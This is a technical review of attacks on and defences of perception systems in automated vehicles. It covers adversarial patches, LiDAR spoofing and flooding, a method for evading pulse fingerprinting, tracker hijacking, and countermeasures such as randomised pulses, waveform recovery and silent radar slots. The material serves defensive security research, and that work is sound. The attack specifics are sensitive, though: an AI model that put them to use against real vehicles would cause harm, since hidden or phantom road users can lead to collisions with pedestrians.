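# Layered defence of AI perception systems against attacks on sensors, preprocessing, models and decisions

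## How machine perception works and what attackers can change

A machine perception system turns physical signals such as light, laser echoes and radio waves into a description of the surroundings that a machine can act on. Automated cars, delivery robots, drones and surveillance cameras all contain one. The signal passes through a series of steps called the perception pipeline, which runs from the sensor through preprocessing, a learned model, sensor fusion and tracking to the planner and controller that steer and brake. Attackers can interfere at any step. A sticker on a road sign, a laser pointed at a sensor and a tampered training set can all produce a wrong description of the road, but they affect different steps, so a defence that stops the sticker may not stop the laser.

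In their review *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe cars, ground robots and drones as variations on one modular design. A drone depends on motion sensors to stay level, and a common autopilot corrects its attitude about 400 times a second. A self-driving car, by contrast, relies heavily on combining several sensors to stay in its lane.

### What the sensors measure

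A camera records how much light arrives from each direction. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) describes how light passes through the lens onto an array of photosensitive elements. These cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of filters, most often a repeating square of one red, one blue and two green. Many sensors read the array row by row (a "rolling shutter"), so the top and bottom of a picture come from slightly different moments. An image signal processor (ISP), the hardware and software that turn raw readings into an image, then fills in the missing colours, reduces the number of brightness levels, suppresses noise and adjusts tone. The resulting image is rich in detail but, as *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out, lacks depth information.

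A LiDAR measures depth by emitting laser light and timing the echo. If the echo returns after time t, the object is at distance d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light; for a pedestrian 40 metres away, t is about 267 billionths of a second. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) distinguishes three ways of obtaining t. Direct time-of-flight devices record when a pulse leaves and when it returns. Amplitude-modulated devices send continuous light of varying strength and compare the phase of the echo with that of the emitted light; they are easier to build but have a limited range. Frequency-modulated devices sweep the frequency of the light and measure how far the echo lags behind the sweep. They also measure how fast each point approaches or recedes, using a single scan. All three types produce a point cloud, a set of 3D points. In *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset recorded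 with six frequency-modulated LiDARs on one car, each frame contains about 508,000 points.

Automotive radar applies the same sweep to radio waves a few millimetres long, mostly between 76 and 81 GHz, as *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) explains. The radar sends a "chirp" whose frequency rises at a steady rate S. An echo from distance R returns after 2R/c seconds. By then the outgoing frequency is higher than the echo's by f = 2RS/c, so measuring f gives the distance. Further Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies, give speed and angle, as *CoVeRaP* (2025) describes. Radar keeps working in fog and rain, but its resolution is much coarser than a camera's or a LiDAR's.

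The vehicle's software also needs the vehicle's position. A satellite receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from satellites at known places, and each travel time gives a distance. UNAVCO's *Decoding the GPS Signal* describes each distance as a sphere around a satellite, with the receiver where three spheres meet. A fourth satellite supplies the time, so the European Space Agency's *Galileo signals* (2014) gives four as the minimum. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) needs no outside signal. It measures acceleration and rotation, which software adds up into a change of position. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) note in *SoK* that this bridges gaps in satellite reception, but that small errors also add up.

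Data from many devices can be aligned only if their clocks agree. *TruckDrive* (2026) presents a dataset recorded from a semi-truck with two satellite receivers and four IMUs. A common clock triggers the truck's sensor groups so that their captures fall within 5 milliseconds of one another. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 7 centimetres in that time.

### One pedestrian, from echo to brakes

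Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car doing 30 miles per hour. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, put the braking distance at this speed at around 15 metres. That leaves 25 metres, or a little under two seconds, for the whole pipeline to detect the pedestrian and start braking.

Several sensors pick up the person at once. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars with overlapping fields of view on its sixth-generation system. According to Waymo (2026), cameras detect colours and signs, short-range LiDARs measure distances at centimetre scale around people and opening doors, and radar tracks distance and speed in bad weather.

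The open-source driving software Autoware is a convenient guide to the steps after measurement because its developers document each one. According to Autoware's *Perception*, preprocessing takes in the raw data, merges the point clouds of all LiDARs into one, corrects lens distortion in the images that the object detectors use, and collects the radar objects in a single list. A filter also removes the ground points. The pedestrian is then represented by a small upright group of points, a patch of pixels and perhaps a radar return.

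Detection processes these data frame by frame and outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a shape and a class. In Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the default detector is a neural network, CenterPoint, that divides the area up to 76.8 metres from the car on each side into cells 0.32 metres wide. Developers can add a second network that uses cells half that width closer to the car and detects pedestrians and cyclists there better. A simpler routine also runs by default and groups neighbouring points into clusters. If the configuration includes a camera detector, it draws a flat box around the person and adds a label and a confidence score.

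Sensor fusion combines these partial results into one estimate. Khan and colleagues distinguish two main designs. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image, and feeds the result to one model. Late fusion runs detection separately for each sensor and then matches the results. It projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the image and accepts the pair if the area where it overlaps the camera's box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds a threshold. Early fusion needs precise calibration between the sensors. Late fusion is more modular, but an attacker who deceives each sensor separately can still defeat it.

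Autoware does much of its fusion inside the tracker, which accepts up to 12 streams of detections. For each batch, the tracker predicts the current positions of the objects it already tracks, matches new detections to them, updates the matched tracks, drops stale tracks and starts new ones. The pedestrian now has an identity number and an estimated velocity. The tracker publishes its list of objects ten times a second, so in our example it publishes about 18 lists before braking has to begin. If one stream stops, the tracker continues with the others.

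The prediction stage adds likely future paths to the tracks, using the lanes on a stored map. The planner then receives a record for the pedestrian that contains the probability that the object exists, class probabilities, position, velocity, shape and several possible paths with a confidence for each. Autoware also sends the planner all the non-ground points and a grid that gives the probability of an obstacle in each cell and marks the blind spots. If every detector misses a pedestrian, the planner may therefore still receive the pedestrian as an unlabelled clump of points.

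The planner computes a trajectory, here one that stops short of the crossing point, and the controller converts it into commands, which in Baidu's open-source Apollo stack include throttle and brake. Autoware's *Architecture design* describes an arrangement in which learned or rule-based generators propose trajectories and a selector checks them and picks one, although the selector does not yet run in release 2.0.0. Some developers instead train one end-to-end model to produce driving decisions directly from sensor data.

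In the modular design, each stage processes the previous stage's output as if it were correct. Khan and colleagues call this the pipeline's critical trust assumption. Attackers exploit it, though errors can disappear in later stages as well as grow.

### Access, knowledge and goals

An attacker's options depend first on access. Someone at the roadside, without touching the vehicle, can put up an adversarial patch, which is a printed or projected pattern optimised to make a vision model err. They can also practise sensor spoofing, which means feeding a sensor false physical signals so that it reports something untrue. Someone who can touch the vehicle has other options. For example, Kühr and colleagues cite an attack that injects manipulated images into the connection between a camera and its processing unit. A supply-chain attacker tampers with the training data, the model's parameters or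 the source code before delivery. Khan and colleagues list a case in which poisoned training data made an ordinary traffic cone the trigger for a lane-detection error. An attacker with digital access can alter data inside the running system, or send inputs to a model and read its outputs.

Published research covers these openings unevenly. Of the 48 studies Khan and colleagues reviewed, 41 manipulate the input to the sensors, seven target the processing and six target the fusion step. Some studies fall into more than one group.

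The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model's design. A gray-box attacker knows part of this, perhaps the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to query the system. NIST's white-box category includes adaptive attackers, who know the defences and optimise against them. White-box assumptions are strong, but NIST justifies them as a test against the worst case. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks were concentrated on cameras and that most LiDAR and radar studies assumed inside knowledge. However, Zhang and colleagues describe black-box radar attacks that work from observed transmissions.

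Attacks on a car's perception of a pedestrian can have several goals. Injection adds a person to an empty road, which may make the car brake unnecessarily. Removal makes a real person disappear from the data. Misclassification keeps the object but changes its label, say from pedestrian to traffic cone, which may change the predicted path. Delay makes a correct answer arrive late, for example by flooding the tracker with false boxes, and denial of service blinds or overloads a sensor until it delivers nothing useful. In NIST's terms, injection, removal and misclassification violate integrity, while delay and denial of service attack availability. Some attacks fit neither group neatly, such as shifting the pedestrian's tracked position by a metre or two, or shifting the car's estimate of its own position. Either can be enough to cause harm. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that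 reach a given goal, so it is meaningless unless the researcher names that goal.

### Four kinds of transfer

Few real attackers have a copy of the victim's model. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that the need for inside knowledge limits white-box attacks in practice, and it describes transfer as a promising way around this limit. In a transferred attack, the attacker prepares the attack on one model, device or setting and uses it against another that they cannot inspect. "Transfer" covers four different steps, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

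An attacker can optimise a pattern on an accessible surrogate model and hope that the target model shares its weaknesses. Results vary widely. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), patches made on one sign-recognition network fooled other networks in up to 74.0% of attempts, but patches made on three of the four source networks had limited success against the fourth, which has a different architecture. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports that a patch made on one driving model worked about as well on a differently built one as it did when the attacker knew the model's weights, although both models used the same type of visual backbone. Similarity between models does not guarantee transfer, however. In *UniAda* (2026), image perturbations from all three techniques compared transferred weakly between two closely related end-to-end driving models.

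**From digital image to physical object.** A pattern that works in an edited image file may fail when it is printed or projected and viewed by a moving camera, at different distances and in changing light. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack by pasting a phantom pedestrian into recorded camera images and LiDAR scans. They note that this method leaves out real-world factors, including light that weakens over distance, pixels that saturate, infrared filters on automotive cameras and the timing of a real LiDAR receiver. Only 15 of the 48 studies in their review include real-world tests.

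Two sensors of the same kind can respond differently to the same signal, so an attack that works on one may not work on the other. Zhang and colleagues report that LiDAR spoofing works on certain hardware, but that newer units include countermeasures and that false objects closer than 5 metres remain difficult to create against modern sensors. The measuring principle also matters. *AevaScenes* shows frequency-modulated LiDAR operating undisturbed next to a Waymo car's active LiDARs, though this resistance to accidental interference doesn't establish how the device would perform against someone deliberately imitating its signal. Some attacks do transfer across both models and devices. The disguised sign patterns in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also deceived the sign recognition of two production vehicle brands.

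**From a model error to a system-level failure.** A system-level failure is a physical consequence, such as a collision, an unnecessary stop or leaving the road. Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks on stop sign detectors cause such failures. They filmed attacked signs along a real road, measured how often detectors missed them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller. The most effective attack made its detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time on average. The car still never ran the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, because the tracker had already registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance. When the researchers redesigned the attacks around the braking distance and the rest of the system, the violation rate rose by around 70%. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning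 Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) similarly distinguishes attackers who choose a model error because it leads to a particular failure from those who cause an arbitrary error and see what follows. Choosing the error is more effective, but it requires knowledge of the system that attackers often lack.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth is a long-standing information security approach to attackers with many possible entry points. It uses several different barriers, so that an attack that passes one still meets another. Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, a comparison of official definitions, quotes Oman's, in which layers "guard against failure of a single security component". NIST's definition is broader and includes people and operations as well as technology. The approach assumes that the barriers will not all fail together. A common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats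 several layers at once, breaks that assumption. An example would be a fault in the clock that all sensors share.

In a perception system, a layer is a defence at one stage of the pipeline. At the sensors, designers can add timing checks or coding to LiDAR pulses and digital signatures to satellite signals. During image formation and preprocessing, exposure control, high-dynamic-range imaging and the ISP determine how much of a disturbance reaches the model. The model itself can be trained to be harder to fool. Anomaly detectors around the model flag data or outputs inconsistent with physics, history, context or other sensors. A simple example is Autoware's optional validator, which deletes detected objects that have no supporting LiDAR points. Redundant sensors and their fusion form a further layer. The final layer is the response, which consists of monitoring while the vehicle is in service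 and a fallback. A fallback is the restricted behaviour, such as slowing or stopping, that the system adopts when its perception is no longer reliable.

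## Why protecting only the model leaves gaps

Writing the pipeline as a composition of functions makes clear how much of it a model defence covers. Let w be the physical scene, S the sensor, P the preprocessing, M the learned model that detects objects and π the planner. The vehicle's action is then

a = π(M(P(S(w)))).

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines a planner as any deterministic rule that turns the objects in a scene into an action, so π can also include tracking and prediction. A defence that hardens the model changes only M, and an attacker can still target the scene, the sensor, the preprocessing or the planner.

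### What a robustness guarantee promises

Some model defences come with a mathematical proof of robustness. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, call a classifier F robust at an input x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x. To prove this, they build networks that limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. For example, a two-class classifier might pick the class by the sign of a score f(x). If the score can change by at most K for each unit of change in the input, an attacker has to move the input by at least |f(x)|/K to flip the answer, whatever method they use.

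In practice ε is small. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Hu and colleagues report results for ε = 1, measured as the Euclidean distance across all pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes the image by √3 (about 1.7), which is outside the guarantee. A model may well withstand much larger changes, but the proof does not cover them.

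The guarantee also applies only to the model's input, P(S(w)), but a physical attacker changes w or the signals that reach S. To extend the guarantee to physical attacks, an engineer would have to show that nothing the attacker can do moves P(S(w)) by more than ε. Each step before the model makes this harder, because the sensitivity bounds of successive functions multiply. If preprocessing can triple a difference in the raw data, a guarantee that covers changes of up to ε at the model's input covers changes of only up to ε/3 at the sensor's output.

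### Attacks outside the guarantee

A sensor attack can be larger than ε. With LiDAR, researchers often express the attacker's limit as a number of false points, and that number has risen quickly. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) assumed at most 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10°, based on what its spoofing experiments could reliably achieve. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes later equipment that injected up to 4,200, and *Hi-ALPS* (2025) cites a maximum angle of 80°. A proof that a defence withstands 200 false points does not cover an attack with 4,200. Attackers may not need that many. In the *Hi-ALPS* tests of six LiDAR detectors, randomly scattered points near a person were enough to reduce detection significantly.

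Removal attacks destroy information. If a LiDAR returns the same scan whether or not a pedestrian is in the road, so that S(w₁) = S(w₂), then P and M produce the same output in both cases, however robust they are, because their input is the same. Only another sensor or earlier scans can reveal the pedestrian. Real removals are often less complete. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reports that driving systems fail to detect obstacles once an attacker has removed enough of their points. The gap left in the scan may be a clue for a later check.

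Information discarded in preprocessing is easier to recover than information the sensor never captured. To save computing power, Pham Cong and colleagues run a detector on a shrunken image, then test where an imaginary object would change the planner's action. They re-examine those parts of the frame at higher resolution. This can find a car that the shrunken image hid, but only if the camera recorded it.

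Other attacks leave the model's output correct, or nearly so, and exploit how later stages use it. Zhang and colleagues review studies in which an attacker drives a real car along a path chosen to mislead the victim's prediction module. The detector can locate that car accurately throughout. Tracker hijacking uses a few displaced bounding boxes to pull a track off course. Other attacks leave objects where a planner will overreact to them.

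Small errors can matter because planners have thresholds. In the braking controller that Pham Cong and colleagues use, each object creates a demand for braking, and the largest demand determines whether the car keeps going, decelerates or brakes hard. If an object's demand is just below the threshold for hard braking, a slight shift can push it over. Limiting the size of M's errors therefore doesn't limit how much the action can change.

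*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) gives two measured examples from collaborative perception, in which vehicles share sensor data. In an attack the researchers counted as successful, false data shifted another car's predicted path by only 0.96 metres on average, but brought it within 2.95 metres of the victim. In one they counted as a failure, the average error was 6.64 metres, but the predicted path curved away and stayed 8.08 metres from the victim.

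### The System Error Propagation Graph

To trace how errors like these spread, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and drew a System Error Propagation Graph (SEPG) for each attack. Each node is a physical attack, an error inside the system or a physical consequence such as braking or a collision. The nodes are connected by arrows called transitions, each with a condition that must hold for the error to pass. A transition can have several sources. For example, an object may disappear from a system that fuses camera and LiDAR data only if both miss it.

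The conditions refer to attributes of the nodes. Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error, from an uncontrolled disturbance to a reliable, chosen effect. Continuity is low if the error lasts a single frame, medium if it affects several frames inconsistently and high if it appears in every frame. Distance is how far the false effect is from the victim, and it counts as close only if the effect is near enough to require an immediate response. Three more attributes cover the error's intensity, whether the victim is moving and whether the error changes over time.

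Two experts drew each graph independently and then reconciled their versions. The team also asked 15 researchers in autonomous vehicle security to check graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six aspects. The treatment of uncertainty scored lowest, at 53%, which fits the design because the graphs list the conditions an attack must meet but not the probability of meeting them.

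The graph also covers only modular pipelines. End-to-end driving models may lack the separate stages where an error could stop. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that, in driving simulations, attacks meant to alter the trajectory succeeded in 72% and 48% of cases against two models that reason in words before choosing a path.

### A phantom vehicle by two routes

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the graph with an attacker who sends false laser echoes to a LiDAR to create a phantom vehicle and make the victim brake hard. At first the graph has only one route, in which the LiDAR detector reports a vehicle and fusion accepts it if the LiDAR's evidence outweighs the camera's. A more robust detector would not necessarily help, because if the false points are shaped like a vehicle, a detector that reports a vehicle has classified them correctly.

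The routes then divide, and on the shorter one the planner reacts directly to the phantom. The planner brakes hard only if the phantom is close, and nearby objects produce dense groups of points that are difficult to forge. The attack therefore fails to meet this condition against many current sensors, even though every other step is sound.

The longer route uses a moving phantom at medium distance. If the phantom appears in fewer than 90% of frames, the SEPG rules limit its continuity to medium, which is enough for the tracker to create a track. The tracker then fills in the missing frames, raising continuity to the high level that the prediction stage requires. Prediction extends the phantom's motion and may place it in the victim's path a few seconds later, which changes its distance in the graph from medium to close. This can make the planner brake hard even though no false point has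 come near the car.

Zhang and colleagues say that existing spoofing techniques can sustain a phantom for long enough, but they also list LiDAR attacks on tracking among the threats that researchers have yet to explore properly. They cite a prediction study in which sustaining an error over six frames proved much harder than causing it in one. The longer route is plausible but still needs a physical demonstration.

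### Three experiments on recorded drives

Zhang and colleagues tested three other routes on nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives. They combined a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data (BEVFusion) with a tracker (AB3DMOT) and a trajectory predictor (Trajectron++).

In the first experiment, the researchers switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker handles each class separately, so it started a new track for the supposed motorcycle. After half a second it dropped the original track, along with the car's history. The new track was still too short for the predictor to use, so the system had no prediction for the car, even if its bounding box was in the right place.

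The second experiment delayed the LiDAR data by one second. The fused detector, BEVFusion, put some vehicles in the wrong place and missed others, including one 10 metres ahead. Earlier studies of misaligned sensors mostly assumed delays under half a second, but some published timing attacks cause delays of more than eight seconds. BEVFusion is unusually sensitive to late LiDAR data, so other detectors might do better.

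For the third, the researchers shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. Everything around the car then appeared to move with the error, and in one case the predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

A hardened detector might prevent the label switches if an adversarial patch caused them. It would do little about the other two faults, because the late scans were accurate when the LiDAR recorded them and the position error came from outside the detector. The experiments show that errors can spread between modules, but not how often a crash would follow. The researchers inserted the errors in software, illustrated each attack with a single scene, and used recorded drives, in which the car could not brake or steer in response.

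### What stops an error

In *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, a review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) argue that a weakness in perception rarely stays isolated, because fusion and trajectory planning can amplify it. "Rarely" is hard to reconcile with tests of complete systems, such as the stop sign study by Wang and colleagues, in which the tracker kept even the most effective published attack from causing any violations.

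Much of a scene does not affect the next action. On three driving datasets, Pham Cong and colleagues examined only the regions that could affect braking, using about a quarter of the pixels, and got the same action as a full high-resolution analysis on about 98% of frames. Errors outside those regions would usually not have changed the braking decision at that moment.

Production-style software adds obstacles to attacks that simplified research pipelines lack. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo uses the neural predictor that earlier attacks targeted only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths trajectories and may skip prediction for objects that move too slowly. One published attack makes a parked car appear likely to pull out, but Apollo would not predict a path for a parked car. Other errors matter only in particular situations, such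 as a late detection that is dangerous only at certain relative speeds.

Sensor fusion also makes attacks harder, since a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the LiDAR data. Researchers had tested only four of the 59 detection or localisation attacks in the review against a system with sensor fusion, and many of the other 55 might fail such a test. But some attacks are designed to defeat fusion, either by deceiving both sensors at once or by making the false LiDAR evidence outweigh the camera's, so it is not safe to assume that fusion would stop the untested attacks.

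The simple formula at the start of this section also leaves out time. *AD²* (2026) notes that a vehicle's output at one step affects its later inputs, so errors can build up. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) observed something like this in a driving simulator. They dressed pedestrians in T-shirts with a flower pattern designed to make the car detect a stop sign. One pedestrian never caused a stop in ten runs, although the driving model detected more stop signs than usual. Two pedestrians standing still also failed to stop the car. When two walked alongside the car, it stopped in five of ten runs, probably because repeated false detections slowed it before the junction.

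From the counts of false detections, one would have expected otherwise, because the model falsely detected about 26 stop signs per run when the two pedestrians stood still and 22 when they walked. The adversarial pattern may not have mattered much. An ordinary picture of the flower stopped the car in three of ten runs, and ten runs are too few to show a real difference between three stops and five.

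### Why model tests mislead in both directions

Tests on production cars show most clearly that model scores can overstate danger. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, sign and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But one of the attacks that worked succeeded every time, although its original paper reported a transfer rate below 20%.

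The researchers attribute much of the difference to memory. Once these cars recognise a sign, they remember it until they have passed it. An attacker hiding a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it, while an attacker injecting a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and an attack works 80% of the time at each, independently. Hiding the sign then succeeds in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰), while injecting one succeeds almost always. Whether later stages such as memory suppress or amplify an error therefore depends partly on the attacker's goal.

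Speed can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian in a T-shirt designed to hide its wearer from a detector. With one detector, the car hit the pedestrian in none of the ten runs at 25 miles per hour, five of ten at 30 and eight of ten at 35. The shirt and detector stayed the same, but a faster car must detect the pedestrian from farther away to stop in time.

Their stop sign results show that an average miss rate may be a poor guide to how an attack affects driving. A modified version of the most effective attack raised the average miss rate only from 71.2% to 74.2%, yet at 25 miles per hour the car ran the stop line in nine runs out of ten instead of none. Most of the change came at distances where the car still had time to stop, and there the miss rate rose from 33.1% to 54.7%. In a test of the detector alone, averaged over all distances, the two attacks would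 have seemed almost equally dangerous.

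## Protecting the sensors

A hardened model cannot find a pedestrian whom the sensor never recorded, so some of the protection has to be in the sensor. This is difficult because a sensor only measures energy. When light of about the right wavelength hits a LiDAR's detector, it produces a current that does not show whether the light came from the LiDAR's own laser or an attacker's. The electronics find the strongest peak and convert its delay into a distance, so a false pulse becomes a point just as a real echo would.

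Energy can also enter a sensor by routes the designer never intended. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the signals that do this into out-of-range and cross-field signals. An out-of-range signal is the kind the sensor measures, but too strong or at the wrong frequency. Above a certain brightness, for instance, a light sensor's output stays at its maximum. A cross-field signal is a different kind from the one the sensor measures. Sound can shake the tiny mechanical parts of a motion sensor, and a wire inside a device picks up radio waves, most strongly when its length is near a quarter of the wavelength (7.5 centimetres at 1 GHz). Sensor protections therefore either make the genuine signal hard to imitate or keep unwanted energy away from the electronics.

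### LiDAR pulses that attackers cannot predict

To place a phantom at a chosen distance, an attacker must know when the LiDAR will fire next. A timing error of Δt moves the phantom by cΔt/2, or 1.5 metres for every 10 nanoseconds. Many newer LiDARs randomise the interval between pulses, so the attacker cannot predict the next one.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) examined nine LiDARs in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* to see how much randomising the pulses helps. On the Velodyne VLP-16, a 2016 model with predictable pulses, they drew false cars and people with more than 6,000 points, each accurate to about 10 centimetres within a scan. None of the six other models in the same test allowed that kind of control. However, the strength of the randomisation varied widely. On one model it typically displaced false points by 1.5 metres, which blurs a false car but leaves it roughly where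 the attacker intended. On another it typically displaced them by 110 metres. Manufacturers do not publish these values in their data sheets, so a vehicle maker who wants to rely on randomisation has to measure them.

In simulations based on the measurements, attempts to inject a fake car succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against five detectors when the LiDAR's pulses were predictable. With unpredictable pulses, the average success rate fell to between 16% and 34%, although detectors trained on some other datasets remained easy to fool. Making the pulses unpredictable adds little cost, because manufacturers already do it to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other.

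Randomisation protects much less against an attacker who wants to remove an object. The attacker can flood the LiDAR with pulses so rapid that one falls into every measurement, regardless of when the LiDAR fires. The object's real points then move to random distances, and the object is lost in noise. Sato and colleagues used flooding to hide five parked cars from Apollo's LiDAR detector for more than ten seconds. In their comparison of removal attacks, the success rate was on average 35% lower on the one LiDAR with random timing than on the VLP-16.

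In pulse fingerprinting, the LiDAR sends two pulses with a varying gap between them and accepts only echoes with the same gap. A flood of false pulses sometimes matches by accident, and on the Hesai XT32, the fingerprinting LiDAR in the study, about 100 false points per scan got through. Fingerprinting reduced the success of removal attacks by 63% but of injection attacks by only 3%. The difference makes sense because 100 points scattered over the outline of a car are often enough for a detector to report a car, while deleting 100 points from a real car leaves most of it visible.

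In principle, a code with more random gaps between pulses would be harder to match by chance. The receiver has to tolerate a small timing error, T₁, in each gap. If false pulses arrive T₂ apart, the chance that one of them fits is about T₁/T₂, up to a maximum of 1. If that ratio is 0.1, a second random gap would cut the chance from 10% to about 1%. But each extra pulse adds laser energy, and the total has to stay safe for human eyes. Dividing the same energy among more pulses weakens each one and shortens the LiDAR's range. Tightening the tolerance also makes a false match less likely, without adding pulses, but the precision of the electronics limits how tight it can be.

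### Spoofing a car at 60 km/h

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested LiDAR spoofing on a private road, using a roadside device that automatically tracks an approaching car. The car started about 110 metres away and travelled at up to 60 km/h, and the target was a pedestrian standing two metres beside the lane. No earlier physical test had involved a car moving faster than 5 km/h, so until recently carmakers could reasonably argue that such attacks worked only in a laboratory.

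An attacker can also get around fingerprinting by flooding the LiDAR with pulses only while it scans the object to be hidden. This keeps the attacker's laser from overheating and lets it send pulses much faster, so it is almost certain that some will match the fingerprint. In stationary tests, this removed at least 96% of the points in a window wide enough to cover most road users. The attack is more demanding, however, because the equipment must first detect the LiDAR's own light to know where it is scanning.

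The table shows the share of cases at 60 km/h in which the detector missed the pedestrian, alongside the share it missed in runs without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no fingerprinting: attacked / normal | Hesai AT128, fingerprinting: attacked / normal |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% / 24% | 100% / 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% / 6% | 100% / 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% / 11% | 100% / 30% |
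| 30–40 m | 100% / 0% | 87% / 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% / 0% | 50% / 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% / 0% | 72% / 50% |

The braking distance at this speed is about 20 metres, not counting reaction time. With the LiDAR that lacked fingerprinting, the attack hid the pedestrian until it was too late to stop. The result for the fingerprinting LiDAR is less clear because, between 20 and 30 metres, its detector missed the pedestrian as often without the attack as with it. The experiment therefore shows a successful bypass mainly at longer distances.

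In a separate test, an attack caused a small vehicle running Autoware to drive into an inflatable car. Without interference, the vehicle had stopped seven metres short. A false wall also made it stop. However, the vehicle was moving at 5 km/h when it hit the inflatable car, and it used an older LiDAR with predictable pulses. Sato and colleagues could not test driving software at high speed. They still consider newer LiDARs essential and want manufacturers to strengthen both features, which were designed against accidental interference. Software could also recognise the distinctive random pattern that flooding leaves and then slow the car.

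### Recovering echoes from the full waveform

A flooding attack keeps the real echo out of a LiDAR's point cloud, but the echo still reaches the detector. The LiDAR records how the returning light rises and falls over time, picks one peak from this waveform and discards the rest. Under attack, that peak is usually the attacker's. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato et al., 2026) describes a method that keeps the whole waveform and looks for the weaker, genuine peak.

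The neural network PULSAR-Net detects false pulses that an attacker fires at a LiDAR. It relies on the fact that many modern LiDARs measure several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the LiDAR by the time it arrives, so all the receivers active at that moment record the same false pulses. Real echoes differ from receiver to receiver because each of the LiDAR's beams hits a different part of the scene. In tests, subtracting the signal common to all the receivers left some false pulses in place and deleted many real echoes. PULSAR-Net instead labels each moment in the waveform as background, real echo or attack. The software then blanks out the attack pulses and calculates the distance from the highest remaining peak.

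Collecting training data during attacks on real roads would have been impractical, so the team generated artificial waveforms from two public driving datasets. On this artificial data, the network recovered at least 82% of the hidden vehicles, more than twice as many as simple subtraction. The researchers then installed the network on a production-ready LiDAR built with a major supplier. The network recovered 92% of hidden vehicles when the LiDAR was stationary and 73% when it was moving.

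Those are good results for an attack that experts had thought nearly impossible to reverse, but a system that loses about one hidden vehicle in four on the move still needs other layers of defence. Processing also takes a lot of computation, because a scan with 32 vertical channels, 1,800 horizontal steps and 800 time steps contains 46 million values, compared with at most 57,600 points after peak selection. The method needs data that most LiDARs discard, and it can't help if the attack saturates the detector so much that the real echo leaves no trace in the waveform.

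### Random chirps and silent radar

Radar designers can also use unpredictability by randomly varying S, the rate at which the radar's chirps rise in frequency. If an attacker sends a false chirp with rate S′, the difference between the two frequencies drifts by |S − S′|T over a chirp of length T. The radar can distinguish frequencies about 1/T apart, so the false energy spreads over roughly |S − S′|T² distance cells instead of forming a peak in one. For a chirp that covers 1.2 GHz in 40 millionths of a second, a 1% error in the attacker's rate spreads the energy over 480 cells. Randomising the start time also helps, because an attacker's timing error of one millionth of a second moves the false object by 150 metres.

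The main drawback of random chirps is that they make speed harder to measure. Measuring speed involves comparing successive chirps, which is easiest when they are identical and evenly spaced. Random chirps also don't protect against a device that receives the real chirp and sends it back after a delay, since the copy has the right slope.

A physical challenge-response scheme tests directly for transmitters that send false radar echoes. The radar stops transmitting at random moments but keeps listening. Once the last real echoes have died away, any apparent echo must come from another source.

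The protection against a blind attacker, who cannot tell when the radar is silent, is easy to calculate. If the attacker transmits in a fraction p of all time slots, the chance of escaping one silent slot is 1 − p, and the chance of escaping k of them is

(1 − p)ᵏ.

An attacker who wants a phantom to appear in 90% of frames must transmit at least 90% of the time, so the chance of escaping detection over three silent slots is at most 0.1³, or one in a thousand. An attacker who transmits only half the time, producing a flickering phantom, has about the same chance of escaping detection over ten silent slots.

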